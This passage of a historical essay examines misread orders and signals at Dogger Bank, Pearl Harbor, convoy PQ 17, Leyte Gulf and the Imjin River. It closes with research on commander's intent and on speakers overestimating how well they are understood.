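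The argument continued after the war. In Hansard (1919), a speaker in the Commons quotes a blunter version of the order, to "avoid being brought to battle by a superior force of the enemy", and calls the order imperative. That version leaves out the words about choosing the moment, which were the best clue that the Admiralty had other ships in mind. Troubridge's flag captain, Fawcet Wray, swore a statement disputing Troubridge's trial evidence.

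The Admiralty never held an inquiry into Milne. It announced on 30 August 1914 that it approved his measures, and a minister's 1919 answer, reprinted in All World Wars' *The Flight of the Goeben and the Breslau*, confirmed that no court had examined his conduct. The court honourably acquitted Troubridge, but he never commanded at sea again.

### The chase at Dogger Bank

On 24 January 1915 Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty's five battlecruisers chased four large German ships across the North Sea towards Heligoland. His flagship, the Lion, led the Tiger, the Princess Royal, the New Zealand and the Indomitable. Rear-Admiral Sir Archibald Moore, his second in command, was in the New Zealand. The slowest German ship, the armoured cruiser Blücher, was last in line.

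At about 9.35 Beatty told his ships to engage "the corresponding ships in the enemy's line". The Indomitable had dropped out of range, so four British ships faced four Germans. The Tiger, second in line, should therefore have fired at the second German ship. According to the Naval Staff, her officers apparently did not realise that only four British ships were in action, and they joined the Lion in firing at the leading German ship. This left the second German ship to shoot undisturbed, and soon the two leading Germans were both hitting the Lion.

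By about eleven o'clock, fifteen shells had hit Beatty's flagship, Lion. Her port engine had stopped, she was listing ten degrees, and the other ships were leaving her behind. She had no searchlights or wireless, so Beatty could signal only with flags, and he had two halyards left to hoist them on.

Just before this, someone aboard the Lion had reported a periscope off the starboard bow. Beatty hoisted "eight blue", and the squadron swung 90 degrees to port. According to a 1934 newspaper in Papers Past, there was no German submarine within sixty miles. The signal gave only the turn, and Moore probably never knew the reason.

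### Two signals read as one

The turn took the ships further from the enemy, so Beatty wanted to resume the chase. He ordered "Compass B" (steer north-east) and "A.F." (attack the rear of the enemy). He also signalled the ships to keep nearer the enemy and to repeat the signal he was making. The Lion's signal staff hoisted all three almost together.

*January 24th 1915*, an online account of the day, blames Beatty's flag lieutenant, Ralph Seymour, saying that he flew the course and attack signals from adjacent halyards and lowered them simultaneously. The Navy Museum of New Zealand also describes the two signals as taking effect together. But Beatty wrote in his despatch that the attack signal stayed up until the other ships were out of sight. Either way, the other ships saw the two signals side by side.

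The Naval Staff later compared the ships' signal logs:

| Ship | What she logged |
|---|---|
| Lion | "Course N.E."; "Attack the rear of the enemy"; "Keep nearer the enemy. Repeat signal Admiral is now making" |
| Tiger | "Attack the rear of the enemy bearing N.E." |
| Princess Royal | "Attack the rear of the enemy"; "Repeat the signal Admiral is now making" |
| New Zealand | "Attack the rear of the enemy bearing N.E." |
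| Indomitable | "Attack the rear of the enemy bearing N.E."; "Repeat signal Admiral is now making. Attack the rear of the enemy" |

The first entry for the Lion comes from a copy of her log made after the action and is missing from the original. The times in the logs also disagree by several minutes. But three of the four ships clearly recorded the course and the attack as one order, and none recorded an order to steer north-east. The captains combined two orders that Beatty meant to be read separately, the reverse of Lucan's mistake at Balaclava, where he separated two orders that Raglan meant to be read together.

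The combined version also matched what Moore could see. The Blücher was on fire and had left the German line. She now bore about north-east from the New Zealand, the direction in which Moore thought Beatty was sending him, while the other three German ships bore about east by north. The turn to port would have made this reading more convincing, since it had pointed the squadron away from the three faster ships and roughly towards the Blücher.

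Beatty had chosen north-east for another reason. The course would take his ships clear of any mines the German destroyers had dropped, and put them between the Blücher and the other three German ships if they came back to help her. If they abandoned her, he could turn and chase them. His flag signals included none of this, and without wireless he had no quick way to explain it.

Moore might not have done better if he had read the signals separately. The Blücher was the rearmost German ship, so "the rear of the enemy" could mean her even without a bearing. The Princess Royal's log records no bearing, and she too attacked the Blücher. The better argument against Moore is that Beatty had already ordered the Indomitable to deal with the Blücher, an order Moore mentioned in his own report. If he knew of it at the time, he had reason to wonder why Beatty would want all four ships to attack a crippled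 ship.

Moore could not easily have asked what Beatty meant, because the Lion was falling further behind and could answer only in flags that were becoming too small to read. If the New Zealand had repeated the signal back, Beatty would have seen the flags he had ordered and probably approved them.

### How the other three escaped

The four battlecruisers circled the Blücher and fired into her while the rest of the German squadron drew away. Light cruisers and destroyers also attacked her. By 11.40 the battlecruisers had turned south-east again, and the Blücher sank between 12.10 and 12.27.

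The ships had lost about half an hour because of the misread signal. Moore then made a separate decision to give up the chase. He had heard nothing by wireless from Beatty for half an hour, had "grave fears" for the Lion, and had a report that the main German fleet was coming out. At 11.52 he took command and ordered the ships to steer west.

Beatty had meanwhile left the Lion in a destroyer. He met his battlecruisers coming back at about noon and turned them round. By the time he boarded the Princess Royal, at about 12.20, the Germans were too far ahead to catch, and he gave up at 12.45. Of the three German ships that escaped, the Seydlitz had lost the use of both her after turrets, and at least one of the others was damaged. The Naval Staff thought that the squadron could have achieved much more if it had not misinterpreted the attack signal.

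### The phrase that was missing

Nelson flew "Engage the enemy more closely" at Trafalgar in 1805. According to the same 1934 newspaper, Beatty asked for this signal at Dogger Bank, but it was no longer in the signal book. His staff had to use two signals instead, one to attack the enemy at a specified point and another to keep closer to them.

The Naval Staff's study does not mention the missing phrase, but the Lion's log fits the story. It records "Attack the rear of the enemy" and, a minute later, "Keep nearer the enemy". Beatty's original phrase did not include the word "rear", which unfortunately described the Blücher's position. The second signal was closer to what he wanted, but none of the other ships logged those words, and two recorded only the instruction to repeat.

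The gap in the book doesn't explain everything, because the book did have a way to order ships closer. At 10.47 Beatty had used flags to tell his ships to close the enemy as rapidly as possible while keeping all guns bearing. Only the Tiger logged any part of this signal, and only as "Close the enemy". Even Nelson's phrase might have failed at eleven o'clock, since Moore would still have had to decide which enemy to engage, and the Blücher was the one in front of him.

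The navy soon moved Moore to another command. Beatty kept Seymour as his flag lieutenant.

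## Pearl Harbor, convoy PQ 17 and Leyte Gulf, 1941 to 1944

At Dogger Bank, Beatty had to keep his subordinates within sight of his flags. By 1941 a commander could radio an order across an ocean and expect it to arrive the same day. But he couldn't see what the receiver saw, and he often left out what he knew because the enemy might be listening or the message might give away a secret source. The receiver then had to infer most of the situation behind the order from whatever the sender had included.

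### Two warnings to Hawaii

On 26 November 1941 Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, handed Japan's envoys a note that in effect ended months of negotiations. He told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that he had washed his hands of the matter and that it now belonged to the Army and Navy. On the 27th the Army sent a warning to Lieutenant General Walter Short, who had to defend Hawaii and the naval base at Pearl Harbor. The Navy sent one to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from there.

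An Army board investigated the Pearl Harbor attack in 1944, and ibiblio's *Critical Period* reprints its account of the weeks before it. The Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th* covers the Navy's side. The Army and Navy warnings differed on most of what a commander would want to know.

| | Army message No. 472, to Short | Navy message, to Kimmel |
|---|---|---|
| How close war was | Negotiations "appear to be terminated"; "hostile action possible at any moment" | "A war warning"; Japan expected to move "within the next few days" |
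| Where | No place named | The Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo |
| What to do | "Such reconnaissance and other measures as you deem necessary" | "An appropriate defensive deployment" |
| Limits | Let Japan commit the first overt act; do not alarm civilians or disclose intent; tell as few officers as possible | None |
| Sabotage | No mention | A precaution for Guam, Samoa and the continental naval districts |
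| Report | "Report measures taken" | No request |

Several people wrote the Army message. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, was away at manoeuvres in North Carolina, so Stimson worked on it with Brigadier General Leonard Gerow, who headed the War Plans Division, and Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations. Gerow testified that the draft first stated that negotiations "have been terminated". After Stimson telephoned Hull, the draft stated only that they appeared to be terminated and that Japan might just possibly come back. Gerow or one of his colonels added a line saying that the policy on the first overt act should not restrict Short's defence. Gerow told the Board that nobody had discussed whether the result was a "Do-or-Don't" message.

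Stimson wanted the commanders on alert for any attack. His diary shows that he was thinking mainly of Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, who was much closer to the Japanese forces then on the move. Similar messages went to Hawaii, Panama and the West Coast.

The officers concerned disagreed about what the Navy's warning meant. Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, who drafted it, said that it meant just what it said. He expected Kimmel to send out scouts and submarines, get his carriers to sea and bring ships and anti-aircraft guns to a high state of readiness. Admiral Royal Ingersoll, who helped with the draft, thought that "defensive deployment" referred more to the Asiatic Fleet, which was to withdraw ships from Manila Bay. The same text went to the Pacific and Asiatic Fleets for action, according to the copy in the exhibits of the Hart Inquiry. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval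 district in Hawaii, did not think he had ever come across the phrase "defensive deployment" before.

Charles McMorris, a senior officer in Hawaii, thought the fleet had complied by sending aircraft to Midway and Wake. He agreed that long-distance air patrols from Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is located, would also have been appropriate. Turner had deliberately left out the details because the Navy Department liked to give commanders broad discretion, and Kimmel never asked for clarification.

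The list of places also mattered. Three days earlier, the Navy had warned of a surprise move "in any direction" (ibiblio, *Alert Message from Chief of Naval Operations*). The new message named only targets thousands of miles west of Hawaii. A reader who assumed, like Grice's listener, that the sender had told him what was relevant would conclude that Hawaii was now in less danger. He would have been right about Stark's view, since Stark and most of his advisers did not expect a raid there. Turner did expect some kind of attack on Hawaii, but he left Hawaii out because he was listing places where the Japanese might land troops.

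### Why Short guarded against saboteurs

Short had three levels of alert. No. 1 guarded against sabotage, while Nos. 2 and 3 prepared his troops for attack from outside. Within an hour of receiving the Army message, he ordered No. 1. His airmen parked their planes close together so that a few sentries could watch them, which also made the planes easier to bomb.

The Army message did not mention sabotage. Short told the Board that everything he had seen suggested the War Department expected nothing worse than sabotage. He also thought the message's wording showed that the Department was worried he might provoke an incident with Hawaii's Japanese population and might break territorial laws in his eagerness to prepare. A higher alert would have interrupted the training of his air crews, who were needed to ferry aircraft to the Philippines.

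The limits in the message probably influenced Short as much as the warning. He could post guards on hangars and power stations without alarming anybody or revealing what the United States intended. Manning the guns and sending up patrols would have been harder to hide. The Board thought a higher alert would not have alarmed the public, but Short had to judge this from a message with repeated instructions to be careful.

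Short later also relied on messages that did mention sabotage. On the 27th, Army intelligence warned of sabotage, espionage and possible hostilities. The Board quotes this message twice, once calling hostilities a possibility and once calling them probable. Short had already chosen his alert when it arrived. The Navy's warning probably also came too late to influence him. Kimmel was still approving a paraphrase of it for Short when an officer came in with a copy of Short's own message.

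Short had less excuse for ignoring the risk of an air attack. In February Marshall had written to him that a surprise raid by aircraft and submarines was among "the real perils of the situation". Short had signed defence agreements that put air attack first among the threats, and in October Marshall had twice objected to Short's plans to use airmen as guards. When the Board asked, Short said a commander should prepare for "the worst".

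Short also ignored a direct order to undertake reconnaissance, and told nobody that he thought it contained a mistake. He believed whoever wrote it had forgotten that the Navy was responsible for long-distance patrols. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) says he assumed the order was misworded. Wood had also suspected a mistake in his order at Chickamauga, but had tried to carry it out anyway.

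His correction was based on a false premise. The agreement giving the Navy this job would take effect only in an emergency, and nobody had declared one. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, the Navy did not tell Short that it wasn't flying the patrols, and he did not check. He argued to the Board that patrols were the Navy's job in an emergency and unnecessary otherwise. Asked when the emergency had begun, he said at 7.55 a.m. on 7 December.

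### What "Number One" meant

Short's alert numbers could also mislead the Navy. Alert No. 1 was the Army's lowest level in Hawaii, while the Navy's Condition One was its highest, with crews at their battle stations. A naval officer who heard that the Army had gone to "Number One" could easily have thought that its guns were manned and its planes ready.

*Did Incompetence Allow Pearl Harbor?*, a blog post on Wild World of Politics, claims that Short reversed his alert scale on 5 November. If so, No. 1 had been his highest alert until three weeks before the warning, and an officer in Washington who knew only the earlier version would have misread No. 1 as the highest alert. The Board records that Short completed his procedure on that date and that Marshall had commented in October on a July version, but the passage does not mention a reversal.

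Short did not use a number in his reply, so any confusion the numbers caused in Hawaii can't explain why Washington failed to correct him.

### The reply nobody checked

Short replied, "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy," and cited the number of the message he was answering, No. 472. His reply was in effect a back-brief, and it omitted reconnaissance and air defence. Anyone who compared the two messages could have seen that he had prepared for only part of the danger.

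Short's reply reached the right people. Stimson wrote "Noted" and his initials on it, and Gerow initialled the War Plans Division's stamp. It also bears a "Noted" stamp from the chief of staff's office, but not Marshall's initials. Marshall told the Board that his practice was to initial everything. He had initialled MacArthur's reply, which was filed on top of Short's, and the Board wondered whether he had initialled only the top one. Marshall did not remember it.

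All four commanders had to report what they had done, and according to the Board, the other three described stronger measures than Short's Alert No. 1. This difference was the best clue that Short had misunderstood his orders, and officers in Washington only had to compare the four replies to see it.

The Board thought the War Department had assumed that Short was guarding against sabotage in addition to everything else. That was a natural reading, since he had not written "only", and "liaison with Navy" could suggest that the two services were patrolling together. Short had already read Washington's message too narrowly, and Washington then took his reply to cover more than it did.

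Short then took silence for approval. When nobody told him that he had done too little or too much, he said, he was "a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it." He reasoned that Washington had far more information than he did. On 28 November the War Department sent him another message, No. 482, demanding precautions against subversive activities. It must have looked like an answer to his report, because it came a day later, but it was not one. Short replied with a long account of his measures against sabotage, and again nobody corrected him. He also noticed that the Army was sending planes through Hawaii without ammunition, which gave him little reason to think it expected them to fight there.

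The Navy did not ask Kimmel for a report. Ingersoll explained that the department already knew about his submarines and his plans to reinforce the outlying islands, and believed that his usual air patrols were continuing. But the department also believed those patrols were far less complete than they should have been, which was a good reason to ask him for a report.

### The attack and the argument over blame

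Marshall tried once more to warn Short on the morning of 7 December, after learning that Japan would deliver what amounted to an ultimatum at one o'clock that afternoon, Washington time. He told Short that he did not know what the hour signified, "but be on alert accordingly". The Army's radio could not get through, so its message centre sent the warning through a commercial company. It reached Honolulu at 7.33, and the Japanese attacked 22 minutes later. Short's headquarters had the decoded text by 2.58 that afternoon. A scrambler telephone could usually connect Washington with Hawaii in ten or fifteen minutes, but Marshall did not use it because he feared a leak.

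Even if the message had arrived on time, "accordingly" would have left Short to decide what sort of alert he needed. He thought that with a telephone warning he could have got his planes into the air.

More than 300 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked for nearly two hours. The U.S. Congress's *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946) counts 3,435 American casualties and 188 planes and eight battleships sunk, destroyed or severely damaged.

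The first official inquiry blamed the two commanders in Hawaii for failing to confer about the warnings. It also named the War Department's failure to answer Short as a contributory cause, according to a January 1942 newspaper report in Papers Past. The Army's Board went further, holding that once the department had asked for a report, it shared responsibility for the defence if it did not tell Short to do more. Marshall and Stark still thought their warnings had been sufficient. Psychologists would later test this kind of confidence in one's own clarity.

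Congress concluded that whoever issues an order has a duty to inspect how his subordinate carries it out, and that a subordinate should never hesitate to ask what his instructions mean. The Dorn Report concluded in 1995 that apparently nobody in the War Department had noticed what Short's reply left out. These findings have not restored the commanders' reputations. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts nine occasions between 1957 and 2015 on which the government refused to advance Short and Kimmel to their wartime ranks on the retired list.

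Short deserves much of the blame, because he had a direct order to reconnoitre and enough warning to prepare for an air raid. But the War Department had ten days to read his two-sentence reply and ask what else he was doing.

### Three signals to a convoy

Convoy PQ 17 left Iceland for the Soviet port of Archangel on 27 June 1942. Commander Jack Broome led its close escort, and Rear Admiral Louis Hamilton was nearby with four cruisers. Lippman, writing for Warfare History Network, says Hamilton had orders not to go beyond Bear Island, north of Norway. Admiral Sir John Tovey's battleships were farther away. The German battleship Tirpitz, based in Norway, could outgun any ship near the convoy.

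By the evening of 4 July the Admiralty knew from decoded German messages that Tirpitz had reached Altafjord, in the far north of Norway, but it had no evidence that she had left. Norman Denning, the intelligence officer who followed the German heavy ships, believed she was still at anchor but could not prove it. Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord, feared that if she had already sailed she might reach the convoy early the next morning and destroy it while its ships were still together. He decided to break the convoy up, against the advice of nearly all his staff.

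Shortly before seven that evening, the Admiralty told Hamilton to stay with the convoy because more information might soon be available. It then sent three signals in 25 minutes.

| Time | Priority | Order | Reason for it in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.11 p.m. | Most Immediate | "Cruiser force withdraw to westward at high speed" | The cruisers could not fight Tirpitz, and U-boats were gathering on their way home |
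| 9.23 p.m. | Immediate | "Owing to threat from surface ships", the convoy was to disperse and proceed to Russian ports | Pound wanted the merchant ships apart before Tirpitz could reach them |
| 9.36 p.m. | Most Immediate | "Convoy is to scatter" | A correction to the second signal |

In naval usage, ships that disperse leave formation and make for port at their own speeds, so they remain close together for some hours. Ships that scatter fan out on different courses. These terms were shared vocabulary, like the flag phrases in the signal books of 1915, and the merchant ships had the procedure in their own signal book. Broome kept a diagram of it, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Papers relating to Captain John ('Jack') Egerton Broome DSC* lists alongside his copies of the Admiralty's signals. Nobody misread the word "scatter", which Pound's staff sent to correct their wrong choice of word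 in the second signal.

Hamilton and Broome could not know that. The Admiralty had promised them information. It then sent the cruisers away at high speed, told the convoy to disperse and, thirteen minutes later, told it to scatter. Each order seemed more desperate than the last. Both men concluded that the Admiralty had found Tirpitz and that she was very close. A destroyer captain quoted in Slightly Intrepid's *A destroyer captain remembers Arctic convoy PQ 17* (2023) recalled that nobody from Hamilton down doubted she was "just below the horizon".

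They had taken the urgency of the signals as evidence about the enemy. "Most Immediate" meant only that the signal should go ahead of other traffic, and "high speed" was ordered more because of U-boats than because of Tirpitz. The one phrase about the enemy, "threat from surface ships", could mean that the Admiralty had located the ships or that it had lost track of them. Pound had reason to hide how he knew about German movements, but he could have added "position of Tirpitz unknown" without revealing any secret.

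Because of this mistake, the destroyers left the convoy too. The Admiralty had ordered only the cruisers to withdraw, but Broome, expecting a battle, offered to join Hamilton with his six destroyers, and Hamilton agreed. They steamed west past merchant crews who did not know whether the warships were going to fight or running away. Broome left the smaller escorts to make their own way to Russia. Hamilton later wrote that if he had known the Admiralty had no more information than he did, he would have covered the convoy until it had spread out.

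The day before, Broome had used his own judgement when the Admiralty suggested that he pass at least 50 nautical miles north of Bear Island, preferring to keep to his original route, where visibility was poor. But he treated the signals of 4 July as orders. After seeing the result, the destroyer captain told his men that in future they would do what they, "on the spot, considered correct".

Tirpitz did not leave Altafjord until the following day, and she turned back the same evening without meeting the convoy. By then aircraft and U-boats were hunting the scattered merchant ships one at a time. The account *Convoy PQ 17* puts the losses at 23 merchant ships and 153 merchant seamen, along with 430 tanks, 210 aircraft and 3,350 vehicles. The 23 ships include three lost to attacks made before the order to scatter.

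Pound's decision to scatter the convoy caused most of the losses, since a handful of destroyers could not have protected some thirty ships spread across the Barents Sea. But the destroyers could have gathered up some of the ships, as a few of the smaller escorts did. Broome took the destroyers away because he believed German warships were about to attack, though nobody had told him so.

### The plan for Task Force 34

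In October 1944 American troops landed on Leyte, in the Philippines, and the Japanese navy sent three forces to stop them. The two American fleets facing those forces reported to different commanders. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet, which guarded the landing, reported to General Douglas MacArthur. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, which had the fast carriers and newest battleships, reported to Admiral Chester Nimitz in Hawaii.

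On the afternoon of the 24th, Halsey's aircraft were attacking the strongest Japanese force, under Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita, as it made for the San Bernardino Strait north of Leyte. Halsey sent his commanders a message headed "Battle Plan". In it, according to Weapons and Warfare, he announced that four battleships, five cruisers and 14 destroyers would be formed as Task Force 34 under Vice Admiral Willis Lee, to "engage decisively at long ranges" while the carriers kept clear.

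"Will be formed" could be a prediction, but officers also write "will" when they give an order. Halsey was preparing in case Kurita came through the strait, which fits neither reading exactly. To make this clear, he told his commanders by short-range radio, in words quoted by Morgan (2025): "If the enemy sorties, Task Force 34 will be formed when directed by me." He kept the verb and added the two conditions he had left out, and Lee understood him. The British Naval Staff's *Battle Summary No. 40* (1947), which draws on Lee's own report, also describes the force as one Halsey intended to form if the enemy broke out.

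The message was not addressed to Kinkaid. Weapons and Warfare says that his radio staff intercepted it, while Morgan says he received a copy. He saw the written plan, but he and Nimitz were too far away to hear the spoken amendment. Both assumed that Halsey would carry out the plan. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, and Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher, who commanded Halsey's carriers, assumed the same. Mitscher was with the northernmost carrier group, which did not join Halsey until about 11.30 that night, so he may also have been out of range.

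At 4.40 that afternoon search planes found a Japanese carrier force to the north. It was a decoy with hardly any aircraft left, but Halsey could not know that. The Naval Staff lists the three courses he considered: leave Task Force 34 at the strait and take the carriers north, keep the whole fleet at the strait, or take the whole fleet north. He chose the last, and Task Force 34, though planned, had still not been formed.

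That evening Halsey told Kinkaid that he was going north "with three groups". Halsey meant everything he had at hand. Kinkaid thought Lee's battleships were now a separate force, so he took it to mean three carrier groups, with the battleships still guarding the strait. The second message was accurate, but it strengthened Kinkaid's misreading of the first.

Kinkaid had been more careful about his own plans and had told Halsey where the Seventh Fleet was committed. His battleships went south to the Surigao Strait, where they destroyed most of another Japanese force during the night. Only escort carriers, small ships with one five-inch gun each, stood between Kurita and the landing.

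At about four in the morning Kinkaid asked Halsey whether Task Force 34 was guarding the San Bernardino Strait. Halsey formed the task force between 2.40 and 4.30, but far to the north, to fight the Japanese carriers. Kurita came through the strait during the night and opened fire on the escort carriers at 6.55. Halsey's answer to Kinkaid went out shortly after seven.

Halsey's decision, rather than Kinkaid's misreading, left the strait open. Halsey had relied too much on his pilots' exaggerated reports of the damage to Kurita's ships. He recognised that Kurita might still "plod" through, and accepted that the escort carriers might have to hold out until he came back. But if Kinkaid had known the strait was open, he would have had all night to prepare. He could have moved the escort carriers, watched the strait more closely or sent some of his battleships north, though they were short of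 armour-piercing shells.

The escort carriers, their aircraft and their few destroyers held off Kurita for about two and a half hours. His ships sank one of the carriers, two destroyers and a destroyer escort before he broke off the action at 9.25. Japanese aircraft sank another carrier later that morning.

### "The world wonders"

Nimitz, who had been following the battle by radio from Hawaii, still thought Task Force 34 ought to be near the strait and could not understand why Kinkaid was calling for help. He asked Halsey where the task force was. According to Naval Gazing's *The World Wonders*, his message read "Where is", followed by the task force's name, then "repeat" and the same words again.

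American operators added nonsense to both ends of a message to make codes harder to break, and separated it from the text with double consonants. The officer who sent Nimitz's question put "Turkey trots to water" at the start and "the world wonders" at the end. *Where is Task Force 34?* (Padre Steve, 2018) gives the full text, with GG after the first phrase and RR before the second.

The signal staff in Halsey's flagship removed the padding at the start of the message but left the padding at the end, "the world wonders". Halsey got the message at about ten o'clock and was furious. With the extra words, Nimitz seemed to be asking sarcastically how Halsey could have lost a whole task force. Nimitz had also addressed the message to King and Kinkaid, which made it worse, because Halsey thought he had been insulted in front of both.

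The staff should have recognised the RR, but "the world wonders" was unusually bad padding. The opening padding, about a turkey, was clearly not part of a question about battleships, but the closing phrase followed the question almost grammatically. It also resembles "All the world wonder'd", a line in Tennyson's poem about the Light Brigade, and the message was sent on 25 October, the ninetieth anniversary of the charge, though that may be a coincidence.

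Even without the padding, Halsey might have read the message as a rebuke, because a superior who asks where a force is may want to know or may be hinting that it should be somewhere else. The three extra words certainly made it harder for him to read the message as a simple request for information. It is hard to say how much they affected his decision, since Kinkaid had also been sending him increasingly desperate calls for help since about eight o'clock.

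At 11.15 Halsey turned the battleships south. Lee was then 42 miles from the crippled Japanese carrier force and could probably have opened fire within an hour. Kurita had stopped fighting before Nimitz's message arrived. He got back through the San Bernardino Strait that evening, before the battleships could reach it.

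## How well senders judge that they have been understood, 1951 to 2022

Stray padding made a message from Nimitz sound sarcastic at Leyte Gulf. Six and a half years later, in Korea, a British brigadier reportedly sounded too calm.

### "A bit sticky" at the Imjin River

In April 1951, Brigadier Thomas Brodie's British 29th Brigade held part of the United Nations line along the Imjin River, north of Seoul. The Chinese attacked that month with 300,000 men on a forty-mile front, according to the National Army Museum, and sent three divisions against Brodie's four battalions. By 24 April they had cut off one of the four, the 1st Battalion of the Gloucestershire Regiment (the Glosters), around Hill 235.

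Brodie's superior was an American, Major General Robert Soule. In the version in War History Online's *The Miscommunication That Doomed the ‘Glorious Glosters’*, Brodie told him, "Things are a bit sticky, sir." A British officer might say that of a desperate position, but Soule took it to mean that the Glosters were still holding the line. Anthony Farrar-Hockley, the Glosters' adjutant and later a general, said afterwards that the two armies spoke slightly different military languages. He thought nobody should be hard on Brodie, who was talking in the middle of a battle.

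The story seems to come entirely from the British side. *More on That Sticky Situation at the Imjin River*, a 2016 blog post, accepts it and traces it to Farrar-Hockley and an interview. But Farrar-Hockley was with his battalion until the Chinese captured him, so he probably heard about the exchange later. The Guardian printed a slightly different wording in April 2001, for the fiftieth anniversary of the battle. Nobody seems to have produced a log or a note from 1951, or any comment from Soule. Brodie's words are therefore much less certain than those of Raglan's fourth order or Custer's last message.

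The blog post treats the remark as the same kind of blunder as Raglan's order about the guns. Brodie was making a report, though, so Soule had no order to carry out. Soule was also the senior officer, controlled the reserves, and could have asked whether the Glosters would last until morning. Brodie's remark resembled a terse order in that he left out what he wanted, presumably help or permission to withdraw, and relied on Soule to work it out.

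According to the fuller history in Korean War Online's *Korean Service*, the Glosters had already withdrawn to the area of Hill 235 when Soule acted early on the 24th. He told Brodie to move a reserve battalion into the four-mile gap beside the Glosters and to send tanks and infantry up the road to reinforce them. The relief column failed because the Chinese knocked out its leading tank in a narrow pass and blocked the road. This account conflicts with War History Online, which says the Glosters had to retreat to the hill because Soule sent no more support.

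If the Guardian is right that the conversation took place that afternoon, Soule had ordered help several hours before he heard the word "sticky". His misreading may have lost the Glosters a chance to break out that evening, before the Chinese closed in completely. It can't explain why they were surrounded, and even if he had understood Brodie perfectly, he would still have had to get troops up the same road.

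### What company commanders did when the plan failed

Brodie presumably thought he had been clear, as Marshall and Stark did when they warned Hawaii. Lawrence Shattuck, an American officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, studied how well commanders convey their intent outside combat, when everyone has plenty of time.

Shattuck worked with four active-duty US Army battalions: two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. The commander and his staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. The company commanders believed they were practising how to write orders. Only the battalion commanders and their operations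 officers knew that Shattuck was studying intent.

Shattuck then invented two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the companies from carrying out their assigned task, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the second, they had finished the task easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck thought the battalion commander's statement of intent gave them enough guidance in both cases. He asked each battalion commander what he expected his company commanders to do, and asked the company commanders what they would do. He then showed the company commanders' answers to the battalion commander, who judged whether they matched his intent.

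Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 per cent. Shattuck excluded three of those because the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by luck. He excluded three more that differed substantially from the decision the battalion commander had described, which the battalion commander had accepted because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 of 32, or 34 per cent.

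Shattuck's figure of one third does not count the three lucky decisions as successes, which is right if we care whether the officers understood the intent. If we only care whether the company would have done what its commander wanted, those decisions do count, and the rate is 14 of 32, or 44 per cent.

The sample is also small. Even if the 32 decisions were independent, the result would fit a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to a half. They were not independent, because each officer made two and each battalion commander judged eight. Shattuck designed his reports to put the orders under strain, so he did not measure how often ordinary orders go wrong. A mismatch was not necessarily a mistake, since a company commander may sometimes have had the better idea.

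Shattuck did not ask the battalion commanders to predict how many decisions would match, so he did not measure overconfidence directly. But in three cases they could see both answers and still thought they agreed, while he saw a substantial difference. The War Department had likewise read agreement into Short's two-sentence reply.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that longer service helped. The officers who matched their commander's intent started by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They also went back to the order and its statement of intent, and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who missed the intent generally did not refer to the statement. Some kept to their assigned mission even though a major event next to them had endangered the larger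 aim, and a few would not act without more information. Some company commanders disagreed with their own battalion commanders about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

All sixteen had given a back-brief, a check that Cardigan could not complete at Balaclava and that nobody asked of Franklin at Fredericksburg. The back-briefs did not prevent most of the mismatches, probably because they covered the plan, and the disagreements appeared only once the plan had failed. Shattuck proposed training for this, in which the battalion's second in command invents three to five unexpected events and films the commander and each subordinate reasoning aloud about them. Everyone then watches the recordings together. A commander with no time for that could still add a question to the back-brief, such as "What will you do if the bridge is down?"

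Writing more does not solve the problem. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent, which ran from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck quotes a long one by a brigade commander who was proud of how clear his statements were. Most of it tells each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander at a later briefing asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, the brigade commander, rather annoyed, told him to "take care of this", because otherwise another task force would not get through. Shattuck thought the outburst was arguably much clearer than the written statement. It gave the battalion commander a purpose he could still use if the plan changed.

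### Confident speakers and confident listeners

Psychologists have measured senders' confidence more directly. In a typical experiment, one person tries to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence to another person, then guesses whether that person understood.

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested how well speakers judge that they have been understood, using 40 pairs of people. Each speaker read out 16 ambiguous sentences. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speakers knew that all the sentences were ambiguous, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

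In one experiment from a 2005 study by Justin Kruger and colleagues, 30 pairs of students exchanged sarcastic and serious statements, some by email and some by voice. Senders expected their tone to be understood about equally often either way. Listeners judged roughly three quarters of the statements correctly, but email readers did little better than chance.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) reports an experiment with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sitting back to back. Each spoken phrase had four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could be a friendly question, an accusation of infidelity, a complaint about lateness or a suspicion that the other person was planning a surprise. The researchers also played recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese.

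| Task | Success by guessing | Messages understood | Senders' estimate | Receivers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences read aloud (2002) | 50% | 61% | 72% | As confident when wrong as when right |
| Sarcastic or serious emails (2005) | 50% | About 56% | About 78% | About 90% |
| Mandarin phrases, Chinese listeners (2022) | 25% | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Mandarin phrases, American listeners (2022) | 25% | 35% | 50% | 65% |

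In every row, the senders overestimated how well they had been understood. The average error in the 2002 experiment was only 11 percentage points, but Keysar (2008) reports in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication* that the great majority of the speakers overestimated their success, a few underestimated it, and about a tenth judged it accurately.

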